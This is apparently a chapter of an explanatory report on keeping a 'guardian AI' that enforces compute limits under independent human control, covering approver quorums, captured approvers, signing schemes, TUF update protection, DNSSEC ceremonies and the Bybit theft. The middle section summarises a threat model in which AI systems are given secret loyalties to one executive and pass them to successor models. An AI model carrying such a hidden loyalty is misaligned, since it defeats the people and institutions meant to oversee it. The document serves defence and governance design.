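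People who approve rules can share a weakness. If they have the same employer, a threat to the company's income affects them all. If they report to the same manager, that manager can hint that refusing would hurt their careers. If they all use one model of signing device or one screen for reading proposals, an attacker who controls it can show every approver a false text. Thieves did this in 2025 to the people who approved transfers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. A shared AI assistant is as much a weakness for approvers as for reviewers.

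An organization can check how independent its approvers are by listing each one's employer, manager, devices and AI tools, then finding the smallest number of people or products an attacker would need to control to get a change approved. Suppose a change needs three of five approvals, three of the approvers report to one director, and all five read proposals through the same AI assistant. The director alone may be able to secure approval, as may anyone who controls the assistant. If the organization added four colleagues from the same department, control of the assistant could still be enough. Replacing two of the director's subordinates with people from a university and a regulator who read the rule without the assistant would help more, because the director would have only one subordinate among the five, although the three approvers still using the assistant could approve a change.

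*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates failures with a common external cause from cascading ones, where one component's failure causes another's. Approvers cascade when one votes yes because a respected colleague already has. Recruiting people from different employers may not help, since they can admire the same expert. Keeping the votes secret until everyone has voted would help more.

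### Whether more people means more care

Adding people can also make each person less effective. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could reduce security. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument.

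Past a certain point, adding approvers can make a system less secure, because an extra component may bring down all the others. An extra aircraft engine can keep a plane flying if the rest fail, but it can also explode and destroy them. Boeing weighed these risks for its 777 and concluded that two engines would be safer than three or more. Approvers pose a similar problem if each one's laptop can infect the system they all use. If each approver has a 5% chance of being individually compromised and a separate 0.5% chance of infecting the shared system, a quorum of 2 of 3 fails about 2.2% of the time, 3 of 5 about 2.6%, and 5 of 9 about 4.4%.

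Sagan's second reason is that people, unlike engines, know about each other, and may be less careful because they expect someone else to be careful. He calls this social shirking. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, gives the example of two military pilots who were supposed to identify a pair of helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see the helicopters clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

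The quorum formula shows how much shirking an organization can tolerate. If a sole approver would wrongly accept a bad rule 5% of the time, a 3-of-5 quorum does better only if each member errs less than about 19% of the time. At 20%, the quorum accepts the bad rule in 5.8% of cases, even if the members' errors are independent. This fourfold increase in the individual error rate is plausible for someone who signs forty proposals a week and is never the only one to sign.

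Third, people may take greater risks because they trust the backup. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might affect the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rocket. According to Sagan, four senior managers at the manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that there was a second O-ring. The cold stiffened both O-rings, and the shuttle exploded. Likewise, a drafter who expects five approvers to catch any mistake may propose a riskier limit than he or she would dare to set alone.

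How much these effects matter depends on their strength. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines the numbers in Sagan's shirking model. If one guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, the force peaks at 84% with two guards and is useless with six. If each added guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100%. Bunn noted that nobody had published data on which curve is right. He also thought that adding guards could make each one more effective, since people who expect to win are less likely to run away. A small force, he added, may have too few people to run a two-person rule.

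*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation built from Sagan's hypotheses. In the simulation, common-mode errors made security worse as guards were added, and shirking increased the damage, but overconfidence in the backup did not by itself make the system backfire. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how real guards or approvers behave.

Hospitals have collected better evidence on human double checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies. Ten were observational, two were randomized trials in hospitals, and one was a randomized trial in a simulated setting. Only three of the thirteen were of good quality. One found an association between double-checking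 and fewer errors, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the thirteen measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

A later study may explain the weak results. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. Of these, 3,296 had a "primed" check, in which the second nurse had already received information from the first that could influence the result, and only 36 had an independent check. When double-checking was required, the doses that were double-checked were not significantly less likely to involve an error. When it was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that nurses chose to double-check, though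 these nurses may also be more careful in general.

These results are weak evidence of how well independent checks work, because the researchers saw so few. They do show how easily a compulsory second check turns into agreement with the first. People approving a rule usually have more time and fewer interruptions than people giving a dose. But the director who tells a colleague "It's just the corrected exponent, could you sign?" is priming the colleague to agree in the same way.

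### Keeping the checks independent

A blind check can counter priming. Like the AI reviewer of a draft, each approver reads the old and new texts before the drafter's explanation, and also before anyone else's verdict. Before voting, they write down what the change would do. For the altered data-centre rule, a sound answer would be "Runs between 10^26 and 10^27 operations no longer need an evaluation." An approver who writes "Corrects a typing error" has not understood the change, and the organization can find that out before counting the vote. The approvers should wait until everyone has answered before discussing the change, but they should then discuss it, because they may uncover things that each of them missed.

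Hashes can keep the votes secret until everyone has voted. Each approver writes a vote followed by a long random number and publishes the hash of the two together. When all the hashes are public, the approvers reveal their votes and numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody changed their vote after seeing the others. Without the random number, a colleague could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

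Planted errors can test approvers as well as reviewers. If an approver accepts two of twenty faulty proposals, the best estimate of their failure rate is 10%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Comparing approvers' results can also show whether they tend to miss the same errors. If two people each miss 10% of planted errors and fail independently, about 1% of the errors should get past both. If 6% do, their mistakes probably share a cause, and a third approver with the same habits or tools would add little.

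Bunn similarly recommends collecting data on how the size of a guard force affects its performance in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. Those exercises have exposed real weaknesses, but the defenders know when they are being tested. Planted errors should therefore arrive unannounced among ordinary proposals. Hawaii's emergency agency also held unannounced drills, and Wiley criticized its software for letting staff send tests and live alerts from the same screen with the same login. An organization that plants a bad rule should make sure the publishing software rejects it even if every approver accepts it, while giving the approvers no sign that it is a test.

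Planting errors in some proposals checks whether approvers are paying attention, and it can discourage shirking because any proposal might be a test. It does not check whether approvers are honest, because one who has taken a bribe can reject every planted error and still approve the one change the briber wants.

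## When the approvers themselves are a faction

An approver may support a bad rule without being bribed, because the person who wants it may be the approver's boss. Suppose a company needs the consent of three out of five employees to change its data-centre rule. An engineer who wants to raise the limit to 10^27 must persuade three of them, but the chief executive can choose who the five are. If one already agrees, the chief executive needs to replace only two others, and the records will contain three valid approvals from authorized people. Dismissing one approver may even be enough, because the others will see that they could be dismissed too.

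A quorum inside one hierarchy therefore protects against a rogue employee, but not against whoever appoints, pays or dismisses the approvers.

### A change that every signature would confirm

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The company had pledged in earlier versions to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

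The decision has a reasonable defence, because a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Critics can reply that a safety pledge matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. Anthropic published the change, which makes it quite different from the director's misleading cost estimate. But a guardian that enforced the policy would have stopped enforcing the pause as soon as its operators loaded the new version. Every authenticity check would have passed, because nobody had forged or hacked anything.

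### Fewer people who could refuse

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace soldiers, officials and engineers, and their developers could make them obey one person. A chief executive whose engineers were all AI systems could order them to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, with no human there to object. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to military systems. The executive might also keep the strongest models for a small circle, which would leave auditors with weaker tools than the people they were auditing.

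In one of the report's scenarios, a safeguard is left out while the rules are being drafted, so no one has to tamper with a file. A company is training an AI system to replace its senior engineers, and some of the engineers want it to follow ethical constraints as well as the law. Management argues that this would harm productivity, and wins. The system will then carry out any legal instruction, however unethical. According to the report, this could include inserting a secret loyalty, which might not be technically illegal.

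A guardian AI could weaken the same human check. A security guard told to allow an unevaluated run of 5 × 10^26 operations might ask why or call a journalist, but a guardian AI whose rules set the evaluation threshold at 10^27 will allow it.

Forethought's proposed remedies include security that holds even against senior executives, separate human teams for different stages of development, and outside auditors with access to training data and the inner workings of models. Forethought also recommends that companies spread authority through strong independent boards and contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, that other powerful people may defend arrangements they benefit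 from, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would never act without an easy opening.

This reassurance depends largely on the last point, which is a guess about motives. The wider argument also relies on scenarios and assumes AI far more capable than anything available when the report appeared in April 2025. But a chief executive can replace two approvers without advanced AI. The report also sensibly favours making security measures less burdensome before anyone wants to remove them, since several would slow researchers down and a leader can more easily justify scrapping a safeguard that everyone finds a nuisance.

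Governments could check the companies, but government auditors also answer to superiors. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, building on Banerjee and Aarne's 2026 report, argue that the American executive branch has good reason to look for hidden objectives that favour a developer or a foreign state, but little reason to look for ones that favour the executive itself. Yet every American institution able to evaluate the leading models belongs to that branch. The executive also has a great deal of leverage over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company may build a model that favours the executive without being asked if it expects that to speed up its approvals.

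Dillingham and colleagues give no example of a model secretly trained to favour the executive. Their argument is about incentives, and it holds even if nobody has yet acted on them. They propose a technical team that answers to Congress, perhaps in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. But Congress has its own interests. Its majority may belong to the president's party, and Congress stopped funding the original Office in 1995.

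### The Archivist and the Equal Rights Amendment

One official, the Archivist of the United States, publishes an amendment to the Constitution once enough states have ratified it. The Equal Rights Amendment would guarantee equal rights regardless of sex. Congress sent it to the states in 1972 with a deadline for ratification, but it did not reach the required 38 states until 2020, decades after that deadline. Supporters argue that the deadline has no force.

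On 17 December 2024 the Archivist, Colleen Shogan, and her deputy announced that they could not legally publish the Equal Rights Amendment. The National Archives' *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process* (2024) cites two Justice Department opinions and several court decisions that upheld the ratification deadline, and says the officials' personal beliefs were not relevant. A month later President Biden declared the amendment law. Michigan Public's *Biden says the Equal Rights Amendment is law* (2025) reports that he did not intend to order its publication, but that one of his officials called the Archivist's role "purely ministerial", meaning that she had to publish an amendment once the states had ratified it. The Archives referred reporters to its December statement.

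Shogan had withheld a text that the president considered law. Whether she was protecting the Constitution or obstructing it depends on whether the deadline was valid. *US Archivist's Refusal to Publish the Equal Rights Amendment Contradicts Legal Authority* (Equality Now, 2024) argues that she was obstructing it. An organization can make it harder for a custodian to block a valid rule by writing down what the custodian must check, such as whether the approvals are genuine and whether the text is the one the approvers saw. It can also name a panel to settle disputes.

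Three weeks after Biden's declaration, President Trump dismissed Shogan. 404 Media's *Trump Fires National Archives Director Colleen Shogan* quotes her post, which said "No cause or reason was cited." Her refusal over the amendment is an unlikely motive, because it had frustrated Biden. The Washington Times (2025) notes that Trump had warned of the dismissal before he took office and had clashed with an earlier Archivist.

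The law offered her little protection. The post of Archivist has no fixed term. Under the U.S. Code, the president must choose an Archivist for professional qualifications and without regard to party, but may remove one at will, provided he tells both houses of Congress why. Three days after the dismissal, the American Historical Association (2025) complained that he had not done so. The law sets no deadline for giving the reasons, according to an Associated Press report on TribLive.

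The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, then ran the Archives for nearly a year alongside his other jobs. When he left, the agency had no deputy archivist, so an adviser he had chosen performed the Archivist's duties, as Federal News Network's *Marco Rubio out as acting head of National Archives* (2026) reports. The Senate confirmed a new Archivist, Bradford Wilson, on 7 August 2026, eighteen months after Shogan's dismissal, according to the National Archives' *Bradford P. Wilson Confirmed by U.S. Senate as 12th Archivist* (2026).

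Congress gave better protection to the Comptroller General, who audits the federal government. According to First Branch Forecast's *Appointments of Legislative Branch Office and Agency Heads* (2023), only Congress can remove this official, by impeachment or by a joint resolution after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The permitted grounds include neglect of duty and malfeasance, but not disagreement with the president.

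Approvers of a guardian's rules could have similar protection, with a short list of grounds for removal and a body other than the company's leadership to judge whether those grounds are met. Staggered fixed terms add to this protection. If five approvers serve five-year terms and one seat opens each year, a new chief executive who fills every vacancy won't have chosen a majority until the third vacancy. The rules must also specify who fills a seat temporarily, since letting the chief executive pick acting approvers would defeat the arrangement. However, the same protection also keeps a lazy or incompetent approver in place.

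### Seats that the leadership does not control

Some blockchain networks have given outsiders a formal say over changes to their software. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A rollup is a cheaper network that processes transactions in bulk and records the results on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Anyone who can replace a rollup's software may be able to take its users' deposits, so many rollups have a security council. Each member holds a key, and the council can change the system only if enough members sign.

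L2BEAT, a research group that rates rollups, sets minimum requirements for these councils in *The Stages Framework*. For the middle rating, a council must have at least eight participants and require the consent of 75% of them. Members must disclose their names or pseudonyms, and several keys that belong to one entity count as one. By that method, a company whose five approvers are all its employees might count as having only one approver.

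The rollup operator must not be able to outvote everyone else either. The documentation of Base, a rollup connected with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes a requirement that outsiders hold enough council seats to block a change. In a council of eight that needs six signatures, three outsiders are enough, because the operator cannot change anything with the other five seats. Base's council has eleven independent members besides Coinbase.

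L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) compares five councils:

| Network | Signatures needed | Members who can block | Who chooses the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 4 | Holders of the network's tokens elect six at a time for one year |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 4 | Voters elect two staggered groups for one year each |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | 3 | No elections and no fixed rotation |
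| Taiko | 7 of 9 in an emergency | 3 | The Taiko team, which included some of its own employees |
| Scroll (dissolved) | 9 of 12 | 4 | Scroll |

The thresholds are nearly the same, but the councils differ much more in independence. L2BEAT concludes that how members get their seats matters most, and that elected, rotating, publicly known and technically capable members are hard to capture. Scroll's members were capable and mostly checked what they signed, and they once found a wrongly assigned permission that the team had to correct. But the Scroll Foundation could remove members during their terms, according to Scroll's *Security Council* page, and the team eventually dissolved the council. L2BEAT thinks that token holders should have voted on this first, with at least 30 days' delay instead of the standard seven. L2BEAT is not a neutral judge, since it was one of the council's initial members,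 but requiring nine signatures clearly gives no protection if the team can abolish the council.

Two bodies may also provide no more protection than one if they have the same members. Arbitrum used to have one council that needed nine of twelve signatures and another that needed seven and acted more slowly. The first was supposed to stop bad changes by the second, but the same twelve people sat on both, according to an analysis on Goverland. Once seven had agreed to a change, only five were left to oppose it, four short of the nine needed to stop it. A company has the same problem if it sends its rule changes to a safety board and then to a risk committee with the same members.

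A high threshold can help an attacker if outsiders have to act to stop a change. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how this might have happened at Optimism in 2024. The foundation behind the network could have submitted a false record of the network's accounts. The council had seven days to reverse such a record, and doing so took ten of its thirteen signatures. The foundation could have bribed four members not to sign, waited out the week and taken the deposits. Requiring all thirteen signatures would have made the attack easier, because one bribe would have been enough. A guardian's old rule should therefore stay in force if the outside approvers do not respond to a proposed change.

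Outsiders can fail together as well. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warns that council members could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), he calls requiring outside members who can block a change a partial remedy that is far from perfect. An outside approver at an AI company might hope for a consulting contract, or be a professor whose laboratory depends on the company's free computing. Outsiders may also know less about the system than employees do, and so have to trust the company's explanation of each change.

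They are also slow. At Arbitrum, where most members check proposals with their own tools, an action takes at least 24 hours on average. L2BEAT adds that an attacker could invent an emergency to rush members into signing. Optimism lets its foundation pause the network immediately, but the pause expires after six months and the foundation needs the council's approval to repeat it. An AI company could likewise be allowed to tighten a guardian's rule alone for a limited time, but need the outsiders' approval to loosen it. A director could still abuse that power by using a temporary restriction to block another team's legitimate work.

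### Dissent, whistleblowing and conflicts of interest

Outside approvers who lose a vote can still publish their reasons. Shogan's statement set out the legal grounds for her refusal, so her opponents could dispute them. A guardian's approver might write in a dissent that nobody had explained the higher limit. The dissent wouldn't stop the rule, but regulators and journalists would know where to start investigating.

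Publication also exposes the dissenters. At Arbitrum, anyone can see how a council member voted, but not whether a member who didn't vote objected or was unavailable. L2BEAT considers this ambiguity useful because it makes forcing the council to veto a proposal harder. Approvers at an AI company who fear for their jobs might want the same protection. One compromise is to publish the objections immediately and the names only when the approvers' terms end, although in a group of five, colleagues will probably guess who wrote what.

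Employees who are not approvers may know more than the approvers do about why the leadership wants a change. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends secure channels for reporting concerns and protection from retaliation, as a last resort if other forms of openness fail. Ordinary whistleblower laws may not fit this case well, because they often concern illegal or dangerous conduct, and a company may be entitled to raise its own limit. Protection would have to cover an employee who reports that the leadership gave the approvers a false reason or hid who would benefit. If AI systems replace most employees, fewer people will be there to notice a problem. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems themselves should alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, though that safeguard depends on who writes the systems' rules.

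Conflict-of-interest rules deal with motives that are easier to document. Approvers would declare their shareholdings, employers and recent payments, and step aside from any decision that affected them. If three of the five approvers own shares in the company that wants the higher limit, only two can vote, one short of the three needed to adopt anything. The organization then needs substitutes, and the company's leadership should not choose them. The rules also miss undeclared interests, such as friendship or the hope of a future job.

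### What AI companies had accepted by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could learn of a planned rule change early and might warn others, but a promise to admit them does not give them a vote on the company's rules.

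On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is one page long. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

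Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If the company raises its limit from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a guardian that allows a run of 5 × 10^26 is operating as intended, so the auditor has nothing to report. The board committee could ask about the change, but the accord does not require its consent.

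State laws go further. Illinois has followed California and New York in regulating developers of the most capable models. Its law adds an independent audit and stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting, among other things, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). When DLA Piper (2026) reviewed the law in July, no other American AI law required an outside audit, though a draft federal bill would have the government license the auditors. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the Illinois law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law sets criteria for the auditor's independence, including financial ones, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

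Illinois also comes closest to covering changes to the rule text. Each large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which an earlier version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defines as the developer's documented technical and organizational protocols for managing those risks. A guardian's rules could well fall under that definition. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A company might argue that correcting one digit is not material. Even if it accepts the duty to publish, nobody outside the company has to agree to the change, and the deadline may come too late. In the imagined data centre, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations that began on the day of the change would finish about a week before the deadline.

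## Signing the rules and guarding the keys

A guardian AI does not observe the approvers' vote, so it needs evidence of their decision that it can check itself. For example, a guardian could store the public keys of the five approvers and a threshold of three. When a new rule text arrives, the guardian computes its hash, checks each attached signature against the stored keys, and accepts the text only if at least three different keys have signed it. It must count keys rather than signatures because one approver could otherwise sign three times.

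Like a single signature, three valid signatures do not show that the approvers read or understood the text, signed it freely, or even used the keys themselves. No signature scheme can detect a threat, but a compulsory delay between signing and enforcement gives a threatened approver time to get help.

### Separate signatures or one shared key

In the simplest arrangement, each approver has their own key and adds a separate signature to the text. The alternative is a threshold signature, in which each approver holds a share of a single secret key and any three shares together produce one signature.

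Threshold signatures build on a method for splitting a secret that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to use it. As in the Dual EC example, the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The person splitting the key picks a random number, say 9, and gives holder number x the share 7 + 9x. The three shares are 16, 2 (25 minus 23) and 11 (34 minus 23). Holders 1 and 2 can find the random number by subtracting their shares, since 2 − 16 is −14, which becomes 9 when they add 23. They then subtract 9 from holder 1's share of 16 to get the key, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the key and the random number add up to 16, which fits every possible key from 0 to 22 equally well. To require three holders, the person splitting the key adds a second random number, multiplied by x², to the formula.

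If the holders recover the key each time they sign, the whole key briefly sits on one computer, where an intruder could copy it. FROST, a protocol that the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591 in June 2024, lets them sign without recovering the key. In the toy example, the key also equals twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share (32 − 2 = 30, which leaves 7 after removing 23). Signing involves multiplying the key by a number computed from the text. If that number is 5, the result is 35, which leaves 12. Holder 1 can compute 5 × 32, which leaves 22, and holder 2 can compute 5 × −2, which leaves 13. These add up to 35, which again leaves 12, without either holder seeing the key. Each holder adds a fresh random number to their result before sending it, because the others could otherwise use the result to work out that holder's share. FROST uses numbers more than 70 digits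 long and needs two rounds of messages.

Separate signatures reveal who approved a rule. A FROST signature looks the same whichever three people took part, and the guardian checks it against one public key like any ordinary signature. The organization can record the participants privately, but outsiders have to trust its record. Separate signatures are usually better for a guardian's rules, because anyone investigating a bad rule will want to know who signed it. FROST is suitable when approvers might face retaliation or when a device has room for only one public key.

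### Old rules with valid signatures

The signed text still has to reach the guardian, and an attacker may control the route. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers diverted part of the internet traffic of Softaculous, which makes the server-management platform Virtualizor. They obtained a valid security certificate for the company's domains and sent a malicious update to some of its customers, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). Such a certificate authenticates the connection to a server but not the files on it. Signing the file itself lets the guardian detect a forged one, but an attacker can still deliver an old file whose signature is genuine.

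The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that engineers began developing in 2009 to protect software updates, deals with both problems. It also works for texts. Repository Service for TUF, a project that makes the framework easier to adopt, lists document distribution among its uses, and The Archive Framework adapts TUF to publishing laws. TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and threshold.

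| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role, including its own | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that the guardian may load | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every file signed by the targets role or its delegates | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot | Online, because a program signs again at short intervals |

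The five approvers would hold the targets keys, and at least three of them would have to sign each version of the rules. Suppose version 7 set the limit at 10^27 operations and version 8 has since lowered it to 10^26. In a rollback attack, somebody sends the guardian version 7 again, and its signatures are still valid. The guardian stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any lower one.

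An attacker who acts before the guardian receives version 8 can block it, so that the guardian never learns of it. TUF calls this a freeze attack and counters it with expiry dates. If the timestamp file expires after a day, a guardian that has received no newer one by then can detect that something is wrong. TUF leaves the designer to decide how the guardian should respond. If it refused all training runs, anyone could shut down the data centre by cutting a cable, but if it continued with version 7, the attack would succeed. The guardian could instead apply a strict emergency limit agreed in advance. Designers of AI chips with expiring rules face the same choice.

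Mixing versions can do more damage than either attack. The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so a technical committee might sign an annex that defines how to count operations. Suppose the old rule sets a limit of 10^26 units and the old annex defines a unit as one operation, while the new rule sets a limit of 100 units and the new annex defines a unit as 10^24 operations. Both pairs allow the same number of operations. But an attacker who combines the old rule with the new annex raises the limit to 10^50 operations, which no training run will reach. Every signature is valid, but the guardian refuses the combination because no snapshot listed those two versions together.

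If the roles use different keys, a stolen key does limited harm. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it stays online. A thief who has it can keep presenting an old snapshot as the latest until that snapshot expires, but cannot change the rule. One or two stolen targets keys are not enough to sign a new rule, because the threshold is three. A thief with both the timestamp and snapshot keys could raise the recorded version numbers to a million, so that the genuine next version looked like a rollback. Once the root role has replaced those keys, the guardian deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and accepts the normal numbering again.

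To replace keys, the root role signs a new list. Enough holders of both the old root keys and the new ones must sign it. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new list needs at least two from old keys and three from new keys. A guardian that has spent two years in storage downloads every list it missed and checks each against the one before. The first list must reach the guardian by some other trusted route, because TUF does not protect that step. According to the specification, safe recovery is nearly impossible if thieves obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold.

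### A key ceremony on camera

Keeping keys offline creates a new risk, since somebody has to take them out to use them. One of the best-documented routines for doing so protects the root key of DNSSEC. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns website names into numeric addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures form a chain with the root key at the top. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), for which the non-profit ICANN is responsible, keeps the key in signing hardware at two sites in the United States.

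IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* describes ceremonies, usually held four times a year, in which the root key signs a set of working keys. Those keys then sign the DNS root zone for three months. Each site has seven cryptographic officers, who are volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must take part because their smartcards switch on the hardware. IANA staff open the safes, an administrator follows a published script, and a witness logs each step. Auditors and other observers may attend. Cameras film the room, and ICANN streams the ceremony live. Seven other volunteers hold cards that protect the backup of the root key, and five of them are needed to restore the key from it.

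A guardian's approvers could adopt most of this cheaply, including the published script and the film. The film lets outsiders check that the participants followed the script, but not that the hardware worked as its makers claimed. Auditors have examined the root key's management every year, and IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN temporarily had to make attendance remote, which gave more responsibility to the few people in the room.

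ICANN changed the root key for the second time on 11 October 2026. Four days later, it announced that the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. It had postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because some operators and software developers were not ready, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

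The long preparation probably helped. IANA published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the change, according to its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can adopt a new root key automatically, but only after seeing it signed by the old key for 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a forger would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month before resolvers trusted a false key. Before the change, ICANN found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it that March.

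A 30-day wait would be dangerous if somebody had just stolen a guardian's root key, since the thief could use it in the meantime. IANA addresses this by publishing each new key about two years early and keeping it on standby, so resolvers already trust it if ICANN needs it sooner. A guardian's operators could likewise publish a spare root key in advance and store it separately from the working keys.

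### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

Guarding the keys does not help if signers see a false version of what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to a theft that the FBI blamed on North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the money in a "cold wallet", controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain that moved funds only with at least three signatures. Bybit's staff prepared and signed transfers through Safe{Wallet}, a web application run by another company.

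The thieves started with that company. According to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a Safe{Wallet} developer ran a malicious program on 4 February, probably after being tricked into downloading it. The next day the thieves used his active session tokens, which are temporary login credentials, to enter the company's cloud storage. They failed to register their own device for two-step login, but the tokens gave them enough access without it. On 19 February they replaced a file of the web application with an altered version, according to the investigators' findings in The Daily Hodl (2025).

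The altered file worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, trace what it did when one of them approved a transfer:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer intended to make.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signature.
3. After the signer approved, it put the original details back next to the new signature, so that the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

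The substituted transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it overwrote an address stored in Bybit's wallet. The wallet was a small program that followed the instructions in a larger program at that address, so once three people had signed, it followed the thieves' program instead. The blockchain had checked the signatures correctly. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the thieves' code disappeared from Safe{Wallet}'s storage two minutes after the theft, but that investigators found copies in browser caches. According to DL News, the investigators found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems.

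The signers also had a second screen. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) notes that they approved the transaction on Ledger devices, small gadgets that keep a secret key away from the computer. Nobody has published exactly what those screens showed. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the likely display in a common browser wallet and on another maker's device, and found long strings of characters that a person could easily mistake for the intended transfer. The most telling difference was a field that had changed from 0 to 1, but Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 there only a month earlier.

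Requiring more signatures would not have saved the money, because every additional signer would have used the same web application. Similarly, if five approvers read proposals on the same altered page, they could all see 10^26 and sign 10^27.

### Letting signers see what they sign

The signing device therefore has to show the text itself, using software that the proposal system cannot change. Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that display a transaction in readable form, which can protect signers even if their laptops are fully compromised. Rules are easier to display than blockchain transactions because they are already in words. The device should refuse any file that is not in the canonical plain form, since it could not show the signer everything in such a file.

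Two hundred pages are too long to read on a small screen, so the device can store the last version its owner signed, compare the new one with it, and display only the lines that differ. For the altered rule, it would show one line with 10^26 and another with 10^27. The approver has already read the full text during the blind check and can compute its hash on a different computer. If the device displays the same hash, the key will sign the text the approver read.

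The approver has to compare the whole hash. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, and people tend to check only the first and last few. If they check only eight, an attacker can find an altered text that matches those eight in about 4.3 billion attempts (16⁸), which a single graphics card can make within seconds. After reading the text, the approver could instead print its hash as a square barcode for the signing device to scan. The program that prints the barcode must not come from the proposal system.

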